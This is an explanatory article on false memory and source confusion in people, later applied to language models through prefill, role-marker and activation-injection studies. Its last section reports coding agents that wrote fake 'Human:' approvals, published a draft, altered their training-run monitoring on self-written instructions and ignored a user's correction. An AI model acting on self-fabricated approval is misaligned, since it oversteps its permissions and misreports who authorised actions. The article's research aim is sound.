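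In a real-life setting, imagining an action even once can lead people to remember it as having happened. In *Do you remember proposing marriage to the Pepsi machine?*, participants walked around a campus, performing some familiar and bizarre actions and imagining themselves performing others. A second group watched the experimenter act or imagined the experimenter acting. Everyone took another walk the next day, with some of the same actions and some new ones. Two weeks later, people falsely recalled that actions they had imagined only once had been performed, whether the actions were familiar or bizarre. Even a memory of proposing to a vending machine was plausible enough to accept, because people had done other absurd things on the same walk.

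These participants imagined actions because an experimenter told them to, whereas someone who pictures locking the front door usually also intends to lock it.

### Confidence, belief and memory

Writers on false memory have sometimes used "memory" for several different outcomes. The broken window can help separate them.

| Outcome | Example | What a study needs to show |
|---|---|---|
| Higher confidence | Her rating goes from 2 to 3, so she still thinks it probably didn't happen | A larger rise than for control events |
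| Belief | She accepts that she broke a window, although she remembers nothing about it | A rating well above the midpoint, or a clear statement that it happened |
| Experienced memory | She pictures the glass and feels the cut, and takes this for a memory | A report of what she remembers, and her acceptance that it comes from the event |

The studies of imagined childhood events mostly show the first outcome. Because average belief ratings stayed in the lower half of the scale, some researchers describe the effect as weaker disbelief rather than belief. Three data sets also included ratings of how much people remembered, and imagining raised those ratings in two of them. However, Brewin and Andrews found no count of how many people reported a clear and complete memory.

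Belief and memory can occur separately. A person may know from photographs that they visited New York at the age of two but remember nothing of the trip. Someone else may vividly picture a childhood scene and be convinced that it never took place. In everyday language, people may say they remember an event when they only believe it happened. In a Dutch study, about two-thirds of participants seemed to say that they remembered footage of the politician Pim Fortuyn's assassination, although no such footage existed. More detailed questions showed that in 80% of these cases, people were describing a belief rather than a memory.

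For the same reason, a person who wrongly answers "performed" in the toothpick experiment is claiming that the action happened, but the answer alone doesn't show how much of it they seemed to relive.

### Adding someone else's word

Effects are larger in studies where researchers also tell people that the event happened. In one type, participants receive false feedback, supposedly from a computer program or a therapist, that they probably had a certain childhood experience, such as loving asparagus the first time they tried it. Brewin and Andrews found that belief rose somewhat more in these studies than from imagining alone. Six of the eight data sets with a rise of more than two points combined the feedback with guided imagery, compared with one of the 11 with smaller rises. The studies also differed in other ways, including which foods they used.

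Researchers make the strongest suggestion in memory implantation studies, where they tell participants that a family member has described the event. In the best-known example, the 1995 "lost in the mall" study, Loftus and Pickrell gave 24 people short accounts of four childhood events, all attributed to an older relative. Three were true, and one, about getting lost in a shopping mall, was invented. After a written survey and two interviews, the researchers classified six people as having a full or partial false memory.

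The rate in later studies depends on what counts as a memory. Brewin and Andrews calculated that 47% of people reported some experience of remembering the false event, including vague images and speculation. The figure dropped to 25% when they excluded images that people did not experience as memories, and to 15% when they counted only clear memories held with some confidence. They regard 15% as an upper bound and conclude that most people resist the suggestion.

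In *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies*, Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2016) object to averaging figures that different researchers based on different definitions. They collected 423 transcripts from eight studies and had trained raters code them all in the same way. The raters counted a report as a false memory only if it showed at least moderate acceptance of the event, some mental imagery and some detail beyond what the researchers had suggested.

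| Classification | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Robust false memory (high acceptance, at least moderate imagery and added detail) | 11.1% |
| Full false memory (moderate acceptance, imagery and added detail) | 10.8% |
| Partial false memory (at least moderate acceptance, less imagery or added detail) | 8.5% |
| Accepted the event to some degree, without a memory | 23.0% |
| Described the event vividly but denied having a memory of it | 10.4% |
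| No sign of acceptance or memory | 36.2% |

The first three rows give the overall figure of 30.4%. This is twice Brewin and Andrews's 15%, partly because it uses a broader definition that includes partial memories. Without them, the pooled figure is about 22%. Scoboria and colleagues also object to treating 15% as a limit that applies outside the laboratory. Some conditions in these studies were controls or were meant to discourage false memories, so an average across them does not show the maximum effect of suggestion.

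The rate was 46.1% among the 89 people in studies that used personal details such as a real teacher's name, told participants to imagine the event, and described it without showing a doctored photograph of it. It was 26.3% among everyone else. A photograph may leave people less to imagine. However, participants were not randomly assigned to this combination, and the studies that used it also differed from the others in other ways.

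Imagining an event seems to add to the effect of a relative saying it happened. Scoboria and colleagues found false memories in 37.3% of people who were instructed to imagine the event and 19.0% of those who were not. Hyman and Pentland had earlier made the comparison within a single study, using a story about knocking over a punch bowl at a wedding, and found clear false memories in 25% of people who imagined the scene and 9% of those who only thought about it.

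These are judgements by researchers who read or heard what people said. Participants' own ratings differ. Brewin and Andrews found no sign that people in studies with guided imagery felt more confident in their memories, and in Hyman and Pentland's study those who had imagined the scene were, if anything, less confident. Guided imagery gives people more to describe, and observers may mistake some of that description for memory even though the speaker knows it isn't.

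In *Lost in the Mall Again*, Murphy, Dawson and colleagues (2023) repeated Loftus and Pickrell's study with 123 people in Ireland, after publishing their plans. The interviewers did not guide participants through an imagined scene, but they pressed for more detail and suggested that the memory might come back. Researchers identified a false memory in 15% of participants after the written survey, 19% at the first interview and 35% at the second. Only ten of the 43 false memories at the second interview were full rather than partial.

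Fourteen percent of participants said they remembered getting lost, and another 52% said they believed it had happened but did not remember it. When the interviewers then told them that one of the four stories was false, 85% correctly identified it, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Choosing the least convincing of four stories after such a warning is much easier than noticing unprompted that one is false, so this doesn't mean they had doubted it all along. Murphy and colleagues identified three people who may really have been lost as children without their relative knowing, but leaving them out would lower the rate only from 35% to 33%.

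The relative's word probably accounts for much of the belief. In two of the pooled studies, 116 people rated how strongly they believed the event had happened. Half gave a rating above the midpoint and 28% gave the highest rating, far more belief than imagining alone usually produces. The average rating did not differ reliably between people with and without a false memory.

Belief alone can also affect what people do. Scoboria and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of studies that gave people false suggestions about childhood experiences with food. Once people believed strongly enough that the experience had happened, also remembering it made no further difference to their behaviour. The shop agent's promise of 50 cans is similar. Whatever produced the entry "60 cans in storage" in its notes, the agent only needed to accept that entry to make the promise, and didn't need any record of a count.

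### Misjudged source or mistaken familiarity

Psychologists have two main explanations for imagination inflation. The first is source misattribution. A person who imagines breaking a window stores the imagined sight of the glass and pain in their hand, and later takes these details for memories of a real accident, as the feature model predicts. The second is that imagining an event makes it more familiar and easier to bring to mind, and people mistake this familiarity and ease for evidence that it happened. They need not recall any detail or have any impression of where the familiarity came from.

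If familiarity alone explained imagination inflation, a bare image should raise belief about as much as a detailed one, provided that both made the event equally familiar. Nichols and Loftus report that Thomas, Bulevich and Loftus (2003) found more imagination inflation when people imagined events in more sensory detail. Nichols and Loftus conclude that familiarity may contribute but that source misattribution probably explains more. The finding favours that view, although elaborating an image probably also takes longer and makes the event more familiar.

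In Mazzoni and Memon's study, some participants were exposed to the events without imagining them. Their belief that those events had happened fell, as it did for events that people had neither encountered again nor imagined. Exposure alone therefore wasn't enough to raise belief, at least in the amount the study used. Goff and Roediger's results are less helpful in choosing between the explanations, because imagining an action five times can make it both more familiar and richer in detail.

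The explanations may also apply to different outcomes. Familiarity could easily move a rating from 2 to 3, because the person only has to feel that the event is a little less unlikely. It explains less well why someone would describe a scene. One of Murphy and colleagues' participants recalled running down the stairs into a shop and meeting an old woman in a navy skirt, and said, "It's weird because, last week I didn't remember any of this". The old woman was a standard part of the invented story, but the participant seems to have known the stairs and the shop from real visits. Source misattribution explains such mixtures better, because the person can mistake the origin of each detail.

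It may also explain why imagining alone has only modest effects on beliefs about childhood. Participants in those studies have often just imagined the event on instruction, and Brewin and Andrews point out that they may discount the images because they know they produced them. A supposed account from a relative weakens this protection by giving people another explanation for whatever comes to mind.

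## How inferences and intentions are remembered as events

People may later remember something they concluded or planned as something that happened. They hardly notice themselves drawing an obvious conclusion or planning to do something in the next minute. When a researcher tells them to imagine an event, by contrast, they have some reason to distrust the images later.

### What a sentence implies

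Johnson came to reality monitoring through work with Bransford on how people understand stories. In an experiment they published with Solomon in 1973, people heard short descriptions, including one in which John was pounding a nail to fix a birdhouse. Later they tended to claim they had heard a sentence about John using a hammer, although the description had not mentioned one. People made this mistake less often if John had been looking for the nail instead. Both versions were about a nail and a birdhouse, so the difference probably arose because pounding a nail implies using a hammer.

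A sentence about pounding a nail more or less requires a hammer, but people also remember things that a sentence only makes likely, which psychologists call pragmatic implications. For example, someone who hears that a safe-cracker put a match to a fuse expects the fuse to light, although it could be damp. In a cued recall test of sentences like this one, people recalled 19% of the sentences correctly. Another 26% of their answers stated the implication instead, such as "The safe-cracker lit the fuse", which reports the attempt as a result.

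Some verbs encourage this more than others. "She washed the shirt" suggests that the shirt came clean, whereas "he hunted the deer" leaves the outcome open. In two experiments on such verbs, readers tended to assume that people succeed in what they intend. They remembered a failure better when the description had not led them to expect success.

In studies of sentences, a person who recalls "lit the fuse" may just be paraphrasing, not claiming to remember the exact words. Experiments with pictures and films avoid this problem because researchers can ask people whether they saw a particular thing.

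### Causes and moments that nobody saw

Hannigan and Reinitz published an experiment of this kind in 2001. As Discover's *The Mind Is Faster Than the Eye* describes it, they showed 48 college students slides of everyday activities, each containing one odd event. In a trip to the supermarket, for example, the shopper passed a pile of fallen oranges. Two days later the students saw the slides again with an extra picture that explained the event, such as a woman pulling an orange from the bottom of the stack. Sixty-eight percent remembered seeing the extra picture the first time.

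That figure may overstate the effect of the oranges, since after two days some students would presumably have accepted any ordinary supermarket scene as one they had seen. A better test compares people who saw the consequence of an event with people who did not.

Strickland and Keil (2011), in *Event completion*, made this comparison using films, each about 30 seconds long, of actions such as kicking a ball or throwing a card. Each film switched between several shots, so the researchers could remove the moment of contact or release (about a third of a second) without an obvious jump. Each of the 58 participants saw three complete films and three with the moment missing. After each film they looked at ten to twelve still pictures, one of which showed the moment of contact, and said whether each had appeared in the film.

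The researchers varied what people saw next. One group saw the ball fly off. A second saw something irrelevant from the same scene, such as a person walking, and a third saw the first group's footage with its segments in reverse order. A second experiment repeated the comparison with new films and another 58 people.

| What people saw around the missing moment | Said they saw it, first experiment | Said they saw it, second experiment |
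|---|---|---|
| The approach, then the ball's flight | 74% | 55% |
| The approach, then irrelevant footage | 51% | 28% |
| The approach and the flight, with the segments in reverse order | 47% | 27% |

Many people claimed to have seen the contact even when nothing implied it, so the highest figures overstate how much the implication contributed. Showing the ball's flight raised the rate of these false claims by 23 percentage points in the first experiment and 27 in the second. The reversed films also showed the flight, but people made no more errors with them than with irrelevant footage, so the flight increased errors only when it followed the approach. The groups did not differ reliably on other pictures that had never appeared, such as one in which the kicker wore different clothes. The flight therefore did not simply make people more willing to answer yes.

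People made these errors within seconds of the film's end. On average, the contact picture appeared about 11 seconds after the film ended. When it came first, only one second after the end, people wrongly accepted it 78% of the time in the first experiment and 80% in the second. These two percentages are rough, because with ten or more pictures in random order, the contact picture can have come first in only a few trials.

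Strickland and Keil did not tell their participants what would be missing, so some might have reasoned during the test that there must have been a kick. Papenmeier, Brockhoff and Huff (2019), in *Filling the gap despite full attention*, told people exactly what to look for. In half of their clips from a Swiss soccer match, they cut the last 160 milliseconds before a camera change, which removed the moment when a player touched or released the ball. In one version of the task, 64 students pressed the spacebar as soon as they saw that moment. In another, they rated, after the clip ended, how sure they were that they had seen it.

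In both versions, students who then saw the ball flying reported more contacts that weren't there than students who saw an unrelated scene. The two groups were about equally likely to detect real contacts, so the ball's flight specifically increased false reports. Students showed no sign of feeling especially unsure when they made these errors.

The spacebar responses show that the error can arise before anyone asks a question. Papenmeier and colleagues also conclude that people fill the gap quickly, because students who saw the ball flying took an average of 662 milliseconds to respond. But this average comes from detections of real contacts, so it is only indirect evidence of how fast the errors occur.

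People might fill the gap by predicting the kick from the player's approach and mistaking the prediction for a perception, or by seeing the ball in the air and inferring that it had been kicked. Papenmeier and colleagues tested this with 40 more students by replacing the second half of some clips with a white screen. These clips still showed the approach, so viewers could predict the kick, but they couldn't infer it from the ball's flight. Students made more false reports only when they saw a matching continuation, which supports the second explanation.

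This conclusion assumes that people can become conscious of a prediction before later input confirms it. Some theorists hold that they can't, and on that view the result would also be compatible with prediction, because a white screen doesn't confirm anything. Either way, the consequence has to appear before people report the missing moment as seen.

Knowing the game well does not seem to prevent this error. In an earlier study, Brockhoff and colleagues tested elite referees, players and novices, and all three groups filled in missing contacts. The study was prompted by a German league match in which the ball entered the goal through a hole in the side of the net and the referee was sure it had crossed the line. *Causality and continuity close the gaps in event representations* found that people filled gaps equally often in familiar and unfamiliar contexts, so the error doesn't require experience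 with a particular type of event. Boger and Strickland (2025) list event completion among the memory distortions that occur quickly and automatically.

The feature model from the 1980s can explain why this error is hard to catch, although none of these experiments tested that explanation. The imagined kick fits between two things the person saw, so checking whether it is plausible won't expose it. Imagining it also takes almost no effort, so the memory probably contains few traces of cognitive operations. The real footage on either side may supply sensory detail that seems to belong to the kick.

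The shop agent's note "60 cans in storage" is a different kind of inference because the agent was relying on a forecast and had seen no consequence of a delivery. A closer parallel would be an agent that finds the storeroom full and records that it watched the supplier unload.

### Plans that resemble actions

A person who intends to lock a door already knows which door and which key, and may briefly picture the movement. They can later mistake these thoughts for a memory of having locked it. People in Goff and Roediger's experiments made the same kind of mistake about actions they had been asked to imagine.

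In 1984, Anderson compared people's memories of tracing a pattern, imagining themselves tracing it, and only looking at it. People confused imagined tracing with real tracing more than they confused looking with real tracing. Imagining the movement seems to have given them misleading evidence that they had made it. Familiarity with the pattern is not enough to explain the confusion, because looking at a pattern also makes it familiar.

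Later work on memory for instructions suggests that people imagine the movements of a task they expect to perform, which helps them remember it. If so, the detail that makes a plan easy to remember also makes it resemble a memory of carrying it out. A plan to turn the lower lock twice and pull the handle would be easier to mistake for something already done than a vague intention to "sort out the house".

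Real actions still leave some evidence that plans don't. In a brain-imaging experiment by Brandt and colleagues, participants took real objects from one of two boxes and either performed an action with each object or imagined performing it. Activity in the supplementary motor cortex, an area involved in planning movement, was associated with later decisions about what they had done with an object, but not with decisions about which box it came from. The medial prefrontal cortex was more active when people remembered performed actions than imagined ones. These results are what one would expect if people relied on traces of movement to decide what they had done, though brain scans of this kind can't show that they do.

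### Routines whose occasions look alike

Someone who took a pill this morning may clearly remember taking it and still not know whether the memory is from today or yesterday. They have correctly judged that the event was real, but they need a detail that ties it to this morning, and routine actions have few such details. Koriat, Ben Zur and Druch (1991) give other examples of people forgetting what they have just done, such as starting a car whose engine is already running or adding a second sweetener to a coffee.

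When output monitoring fails, people may repeat an act because they wrongly believe they haven't done it, or leave it undone because they wrongly believe they have. Only the second mistake involves remembering an intention as an event.

In *Telling the Same Story Twice*, Koriat, Ben-Zur and Sheffer (1988) studied repetition, which people often associate with old age. Older and younger participants learned a list of words and then recalled as many as they could. The older participants remembered fewer words but were more likely to say the same word twice. Forgetting the list can't easily explain this, because someone who repeats a word has remembered it but forgotten having said it.

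*Telling the same story twice* also compared output monitoring with input monitoring, which is keeping track of what one has received from outside. The older participants had more trouble with output. Their most frequent error was to classify something they had already produced as not yet produced, the mistake that would lead a person to tell a story again.

Einstein and colleagues (1998) had participants work through a series of activities and remember to make a particular response once during each, some time after the first 30 seconds. After each activity, the researchers asked whether they had done it. Younger and older adults both sometimes lost track, and a mistaken belief about whether they had responded could lead them to respond twice or not at all. Because the response was the same in every activity, remembering it from an earlier one didn't help them decide whether they had made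 it in the current one.

Another pair of experiments suggests that age affects which mistake people tend to make. Younger and older adults had to press a key whenever an item from a certain category appeared. Some items appeared again, and participants pressed a different key if they remembered responding the first time. The younger adults forgot fewer of the responses they had made. But when they had missed an item, they were clearly biased towards claiming they had responded to it. The older adults did this much less often.

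This bias is closer to the problem of the unlocked door than repetition is. The younger adults may have reasoned that they must have responded because they usually remembered to, or they may have mistaken their intention to respond for having responded. The experiments' results fit both explanations. In either case, a generally reliable person has a reason to assume they acted when they can't remember, and they will usually be right.

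In 1935, the psychologist Kurt Lewin proposed that an intention creates a kind of tension, which completing the task releases. People who have to stop partway through a task should therefore feel drawn back to it and remember it better. But people don't seem able to rely on the absence of tension to know that they have, for example, locked the door. Koriat and Ben Zur note that people who are unsure whether they have acted look for confirmation, such as by asking "Have I told this story before?", which they would have little need to do if the feeling were dependable.

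### What reduces these errors

Warnings and close attention do little to prevent event completion. Papenmeier and colleagues told participants which moment might be missing, and the participants still reported seeing it. It might work better for someone who has to report on a sequence to write down what they saw before learning how it ended, since the white-screen clips, which did not show the outcome, did not increase false reports. These experiments did not test this remedy, and people who could respond immediately still made errors once the next scene began, so the note would have to be written very early.

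For actions, doing something more distinctive at the time can help. Speaking aloud helped in the word-pair experiment by Garrison and colleagues. They suggest that preparing to say a word one has just thought of takes more planning than repeating a word one has just seen or heard. This would make the two kinds of memory more different, even though people also said the presented words aloud. Speaking also helped people recognise the pairs, with scores of 89%, compared with 83% after thinking.

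Speaking did not reduce people's bias towards judging that they had perceived words they had supplied themselves. The advantage of printed over spoken words probably arises because inner speech resembles a heard voice, and it appeared only for words that people had supplied themselves. This makes it doubtful that saying "I am locking the door" in one's head would help much, though saying it aloud might. However, an experiment on word pairs is only modest evidence about remembering whether one locked a door.

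More direct evidence comes from the experiments in which people responded to repeated items. Making the response more elaborate improved younger adults' performance, presumably because it gave them more details to remember about having acted, which a missed item would not have produced.

People can mistake imagining an action for having done it, even when the action is unusual, if they imagine it repeatedly. Thomas and Loftus had 210 participants perform or imagine ordinary actions, such as flipping a coin, and bizarre ones, such as sitting on dice. A day later, the participants imagined various actions, including some new ones. Two weeks after that, the more often they had imagined an action, the more often they claimed to have performed it in the first session, whether the action was ordinary or bizarre. An action's strangeness helps people judge whether they did it only if the memory of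 doing it contains something that the memory of imagining it lacks.

Koriat, Ben Zur and Druch argue that people go back to check a door partly to create a specific episode that they can remember later as evidence. A person who rattles the handle while the neighbour's dog barks has a memory specific to that morning. But if they check the same way every morning, the checks will start to resemble one another too, and the person may remember yesterday's check instead of today's.

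An external mark avoids this because the person doesn't need to remember the act. Koriat and Ben Zur's example of a secretary with a memo pad is an argument for such marks rather than experimental evidence, and the secretary has to update the pad herself. A pill box with a compartment for each day needs no separate updating, since taking the pill out empties the compartment. If Tuesday's compartment is empty on Tuesday evening, the pill has left the box, but the person could still have put it down and forgotten to swallow it.

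## Whether language models can tell their own words from what they were given

A language model's transcript records where each block of text came from, because the software labels each block with its role. The model's internal activity may also hold some evidence, because a model processes text differently depending on how likely it was to write it. Experiments so far suggest that models often fail to use either the labels or the internal evidence.

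### What a model has to go on

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) explains that a model reads a single stream of text divided into roles such as user and tool. The software marks these divisions by inserting special symbols, called role markers, around each turn. Position also gives a slight clue to the role, since text right after a tool call is probably a result and text right after a question is probably a reply.

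A marker shows a text's role in the conversation, not necessarily who wrote it. Developers can write the start of the assistant's reply and have the model continue it, a technique called prefilling. Testers also copy transcripts from one model into another. In both cases the inserted words have the same marker as the model's own.

A text's style can also outweigh its role marker. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* describes an experiment with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes were trained on identical passages of web text wrapped in different role markers, so they could learn only the effect of the marker. When a text's style did not match its marker, style had more influence on how the model represented the speaker.

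The remaining evidence is in the model's internal activity. At each word, a model computes a large set of numbers, called activations, which include its prediction of the next word. Later steps can use these activations as long as the text stays in the context window. But the model does essentially the same computation on a word whether it chose the word or someone else inserted it, so it keeps no separate trace of having written it. It can only compare the word with what it had predicted. Judging this way, it would mistake a well-chosen insertion for its own text and an improbable word of its own for an insertion.

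Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found a sign of this in how uncertain models are about the next word. They measured the uncertainty as entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the probability the model gives to each possible next word, or piece of a word, and the sum covers all of them. H is 0 if one word is certain and 0.69 if two are equally likely. Five models read answers to the same 20 prompts, some their own and some by the other four. Every model had lower entropy when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. In Llama 3.1 70B, the model examined most closely, placing the text in the assistant's turn lowered entropy further. The same model before it was trained as an assistant showed almost none of this. The advantage for a model's own text grew with model size, from near zero at about two billion parameters to between 0.1 and 0.4 at about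 70 billion.

A model may have lower entropy on its own words and still be wrong about who wrote them when a user asks. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that models can also say, when asked, whether their reply contains a prefill, but that this relies on a different mechanism, which operates only just before the answer.

People recognise their own thoughts partly by traces of mental effort. The nearest equivalent in a transcript is the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but software often deletes it when the user's next message arrives. According to Anthropic's documentation, as quoted on the LessWrong page *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, earlier Claude models lose the reasoning from previous turns, while Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and later versions keep it by default.

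### A word-pair test of six open models

In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) adapted a task that psychologists use with people. In half of the trials, the model received a pair of related words and had to copy the second. In the other half, it received only the first word and had to supply a second. It also rated how related the words were, then labeled the second word "external" (given to it) or "internal" (its own) and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

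Anyone can download and run the six models. Four were versions of Google's Gemma 3, with 12 or 27 billion parameters, each size with and without extra training that prepares a model for compression. The other two were Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and the larger Llama 4.

Ranjan and colleagues compared three ways of arranging the conversation:

- **Single turn:** the model did all four parts of a trial in one reply.
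- **Trial chain:** it did the same four parts in four successive turns.
- **Episodic chain:** it worked through 10 or 20 word pairs, and only then answered questions about where the words had come from, still within one conversation. In half of these runs, each new message began with feedback on the model's last response.

| When the model judged the word's origin | Given words correct | Own words correct | Average of the two |
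|---|---|---|---|
| At once (single turn or trial chain) | Varied widely by model | 100% | – |
| After a delay, all runs | 66.4% | 47.6% | 57.0% |
| After a delay, without feedback | 76.3% | 38.5% | 57.4% |
| After a delay, with feedback | 56.5% | 56.7% | 56.6% |

The perfect score in the first row is less impressive than it looks because the exchange was still in the model's context, so the model only had to check whether the prompt contained a second word. Most models also tended to answer "internal", and a model that always did so would score 100% on its own words. In the trial chain, Gemma 3 12B identified all of its own words but only 47.9% of the given ones, which is about chance. Llama 3.3 did much better on given words, scoring 94.4% in a single turn and 100% in the trial chain.

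Many of the errors on given words began before the model judged their origin. Sometimes it copied the word incorrectly, which Ranjan and colleagues call a reading hallucination. For example, if the user supplies "bed, pillow" and the model copies it as "bed, sleep", answering "internal" for the second word counts as a mistake, even though the model produced "sleep" itself. In the immediate tests, a copying error was the strongest predictor of a wrong attribution.

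But copying errors don't explain everything. Gemma 3 12B miscopied 63.2% of the given words in the single-turn arrangement and only 10.4% in the trial chain, yet its attributions got worse. Its accuracy on correctly copied words fell from 100% to 53.5%. Ranjan and colleagues' regression predicts at least 90.9% accuracy on such words in the models for which it gave reliable estimates, which fits most of these models fairly well but not Gemma 3 12B.

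After a delay, the models did better on given words than on their own, and Ranjan and colleagues connect this to the Johnson-Raye model, in which perceived items leave more perceptual detail. A simpler explanation is that most models just preferred the answer "external". Signal detection theory offers a way to separate the ability to tell two things apart from a preference for one answer:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

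H is now the share of the model's own words that it called "internal", and F is the same share for given words. The function z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A model that calls 20% of both kinds "internal" classifies 80% of given words and 20% of its own correctly, and its d′ is 0 because it can't tell them apart. A model that classifies 84% of each kind correctly has a d′ of about 2.

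Without feedback, most of the models had a d′ near 0. Llama 3.3 was the exception, with a d′ of 2.01 after 10 word pairs and 1.62 after 20. The compressed-training version of Gemma 3 27B shows the preference most clearly. In 376 of its 400 runs without feedback, it got all of its own words wrong, and in the other 24 it got them all right. A model that judged each word separately would be unlikely to produce such all-or-nothing results.

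These failures are hard to explain as forgetting, since the evidence should still have been in the conversation. But the model had to check the user's turn to see whether the second word was there. It had written that word in both kinds of trial, either by copying or by choosing, so the marker on its own turn couldn't distinguish them. Ranjan and colleagues also left the maximum context length at their software's default. If the longer conversations outgrew that limit, the early pairs would have dropped out and the model could only have guessed.

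Feedback barely changed average accuracy (last column of the table). It made the models better on their own words and worse on given ones, though individual models reacted very differently. Llama 3.3 improved to a d′ of 2.28 after 10 pairs. Gemma 3 12B fell to −0.95, which means it distinguished the two kinds of word to some extent but reversed the answers. Feedback also multiplied the odds of a copying error by 3.7. It may have helped so little because it marked responses only as right or wrong, without giving a reason.

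The models' confidence was not a very useful guide to their accuracy either. In the immediate tests, they were more confident when they were right. After a delay, average confidence within a run differed by only 0.001 points on the six-point scale between right and wrong answers. Without feedback, the models were slightly more confident in right answers (by 0.06 points), but with feedback they were less confident in them by about the same amount, so the two differences nearly cancelled out. Ratings depended far more on which model was answering than on whether the answer was correct. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy for given words than for the models' own, but Ranjan and colleagues could calculate this in fewer than half of the cases, because in the rest the model's accuracy or confidence never varied.

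The six models Ranjan and colleagues tested came from only two families and included none of the most capable systems from the leading companies. They call the internal condition "imagined", but this means only that the model produced the word, not that it pictured anything. An agent also faces a more complicated task than remembering a list of word pairs, because it has to distinguish tool results, documents and old notes as well as the user's words.

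Even a perfect score on this task would not solve the shop agent's problem. The agent wrote both the note that it had sent an order and the note "60 cans in storage", so recognizing both as its own would not help it determine which one was supported by a tool result.

### Words placed in a model's mouth

The word-pair task measures how often models are right but not what they base their answers on. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) looked for that basis by altering a model's activations directly. The work first appeared in October 2025 with Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models*.

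Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He then prefilled the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". In the next turn, he asked whether the model had meant to say that or had said it by accident. The models normally answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

A model could reach this answer by rereading the sentence and working out what it would have said. Or it could use the activations from before its reply, which already contained a prediction of what it was about to say. To find out which, Lindsey made a pattern of activity that represented "bread" by recording the activations just before the model answered a request to talk about bread, then subtracting the average for other words. He repeated the test with the same text, but added this pattern to the activations on the original sentence, before the prefilled word.

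With the pattern added, Claude Opus 4.1 apologised for the word less often and more often accepted it as intended. It also made up reasons for having thought of it. Lindsey ran the test on 50 pairs of sentences and words, with two controls. Adding the pattern for a random other word did not have the same effect, so disturbing the activations was not enough by itself. Adding the right pattern later, on the question about whether the word was an accident, did not have the same effect either. The model's answer therefore depended on what its activations had represented before the word appeared.

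This suggests that the cue is whether a word matches the model's earlier prediction. The cue is sensible because a model usually writes what it predicted, but it can fail. Lindsey made the model claim a word it had not chosen by making that word seem expected. The effect was clearest in Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested. He stresses that such abilities are unreliable, that the conditions are unnatural and that the mechanism could be quite shallow.

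The prefill test was most sensitive to changes in layers just past the model's middle, whereas noticing an injected concept depended on layers about two-thirds of the way through. Later studies of injected concepts may therefore be weak evidence about prefills. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect that something was wrong without reliably identifying what it was. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces the detection of injected concepts to training after pretraining.

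A test closer to ordinary use changes only the text, not the model's activations. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on frontier models in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They gave the models trivial choices, such as indie games or blockbuster games, and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way in seven different wordings. They then inserted text favouring the other option into the model's reasoning, its reply or an earlier turn, and asked the model whether all the assistant's text was its own. The model had to answer "me" or "not me".

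Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and never flagged a conversation without one. Its flags were therefore reliable in this test, but it accepted most of the insertions as its own, so its claims to have written something were not. With the strongest prompting the researchers tried, it flagged 95% of the insertions in its reasoning, so the low rates partly reflect how they asked.

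In about a quarter of trials where the argument was inserted into its reasoning or an earlier turn, Opus 4.5 also abandoned the argument and went back to its usual preference, but still answered "me". This fits Asvin G. and Lindsey's finding that models use different mechanisms to react to foreign text and to report on it explicitly.

In longer transcripts of coding work, the models relied on some unhelpful cues to judge authorship. Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to label a run as their own if it had succeeded. An agent that judged its log this way would tend to attribute its own mistakes to others. Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" to almost everything, including most of its own successful runs. Opus 4.5 cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had accidentally inserted into another model's messages, and removing the tags changed the results substantially. Wang,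 Mahajan and colleagues conclude that some of the models' apparent ability to recognise authorship comes from superficial cues like these.

All of these models were answering a direct question about authorship, which agents seldom get mid-task. *Prefill awareness*, an earlier study by Africa, Souly and colleagues with several of the same researchers, found that models rarely raised the matter on their own.

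### Agents that answer their own questions

Since January 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have described cases in which it treated its own words as theirs. The programmer Gareth Dwyer asked it to find the five worst typos or errors in a draft article. It found five, then wrote that they were all intentional and should stay, told itself to deploy, and published the draft. When he challenged it, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" Dwyer (2026) also recounts in *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code* that it once asked him whether to continue a search for flights, then wrote his answer for him, which thanked the agent and promised to check one of the routes manually.

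Other people have posted similar stories. Two users on LessWrong left Claude Code monitoring training runs, and it began to write messages that started with "Human:" and told it to change how it monitored the runs. It made the changes. Another user saw it ask whether to save some work and then write "Yes, please commit". The user interrupted to say they hadn't typed this, and the agent disregarded the message. In Cursor, a different coding tool, a user running Claude Opus 4.7 reported in *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* that the agent had offered several options and then acted on a choice the user never made.

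These accounts are anecdotal. They come from people who noticed something strange and posted about it, often with screenshots, and they don't show how many sessions ran normally. Dwyer saw the problem a few times in one day and then not again for months.

In *Claude mixes up who said what* (2026), Dwyer argued that the surrounding software was at fault because it was somehow labelling the model's internal messages as the user's. If so, the model was correctly reading a mislabelled transcript. Alternatively, the model may write something that looks like a user's turn inside its own, and later respond to it as if the user had sent it, even though the transcript labels it correctly.

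The second explanation is plausible because models learn to predict all kinds of text, including what a user is likely to say next. Software normally stops the model at the marker that ends its turn. But the word "Human:" in ordinary text isn't a marker, so the model can keep writing after it. The approval is then in the assistant's turn but sounds like the user. In the probe experiment, style dominated in this kind of conflict.

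In response to a user's report, Cursor's staff confirmed two separate bugs. Their software sometimes added a message telling the model to continue after an interruption that had not occurred, and the model sometimes reproduced in its own output the tags that surround a user's message.

Anthropic's release notes for Claude Code also describe mistakes in both directions. In June 2026, Anthropic fixed a labelling error in which the software treated scheduled tasks and automatic messages from other programs as keyboard input, so that they could approve a pending action. The changelog also describes the reverse mistake, in which messages that a user typed while viewing a subagent (a helper agent working for the main one) appeared to come from the main AI.

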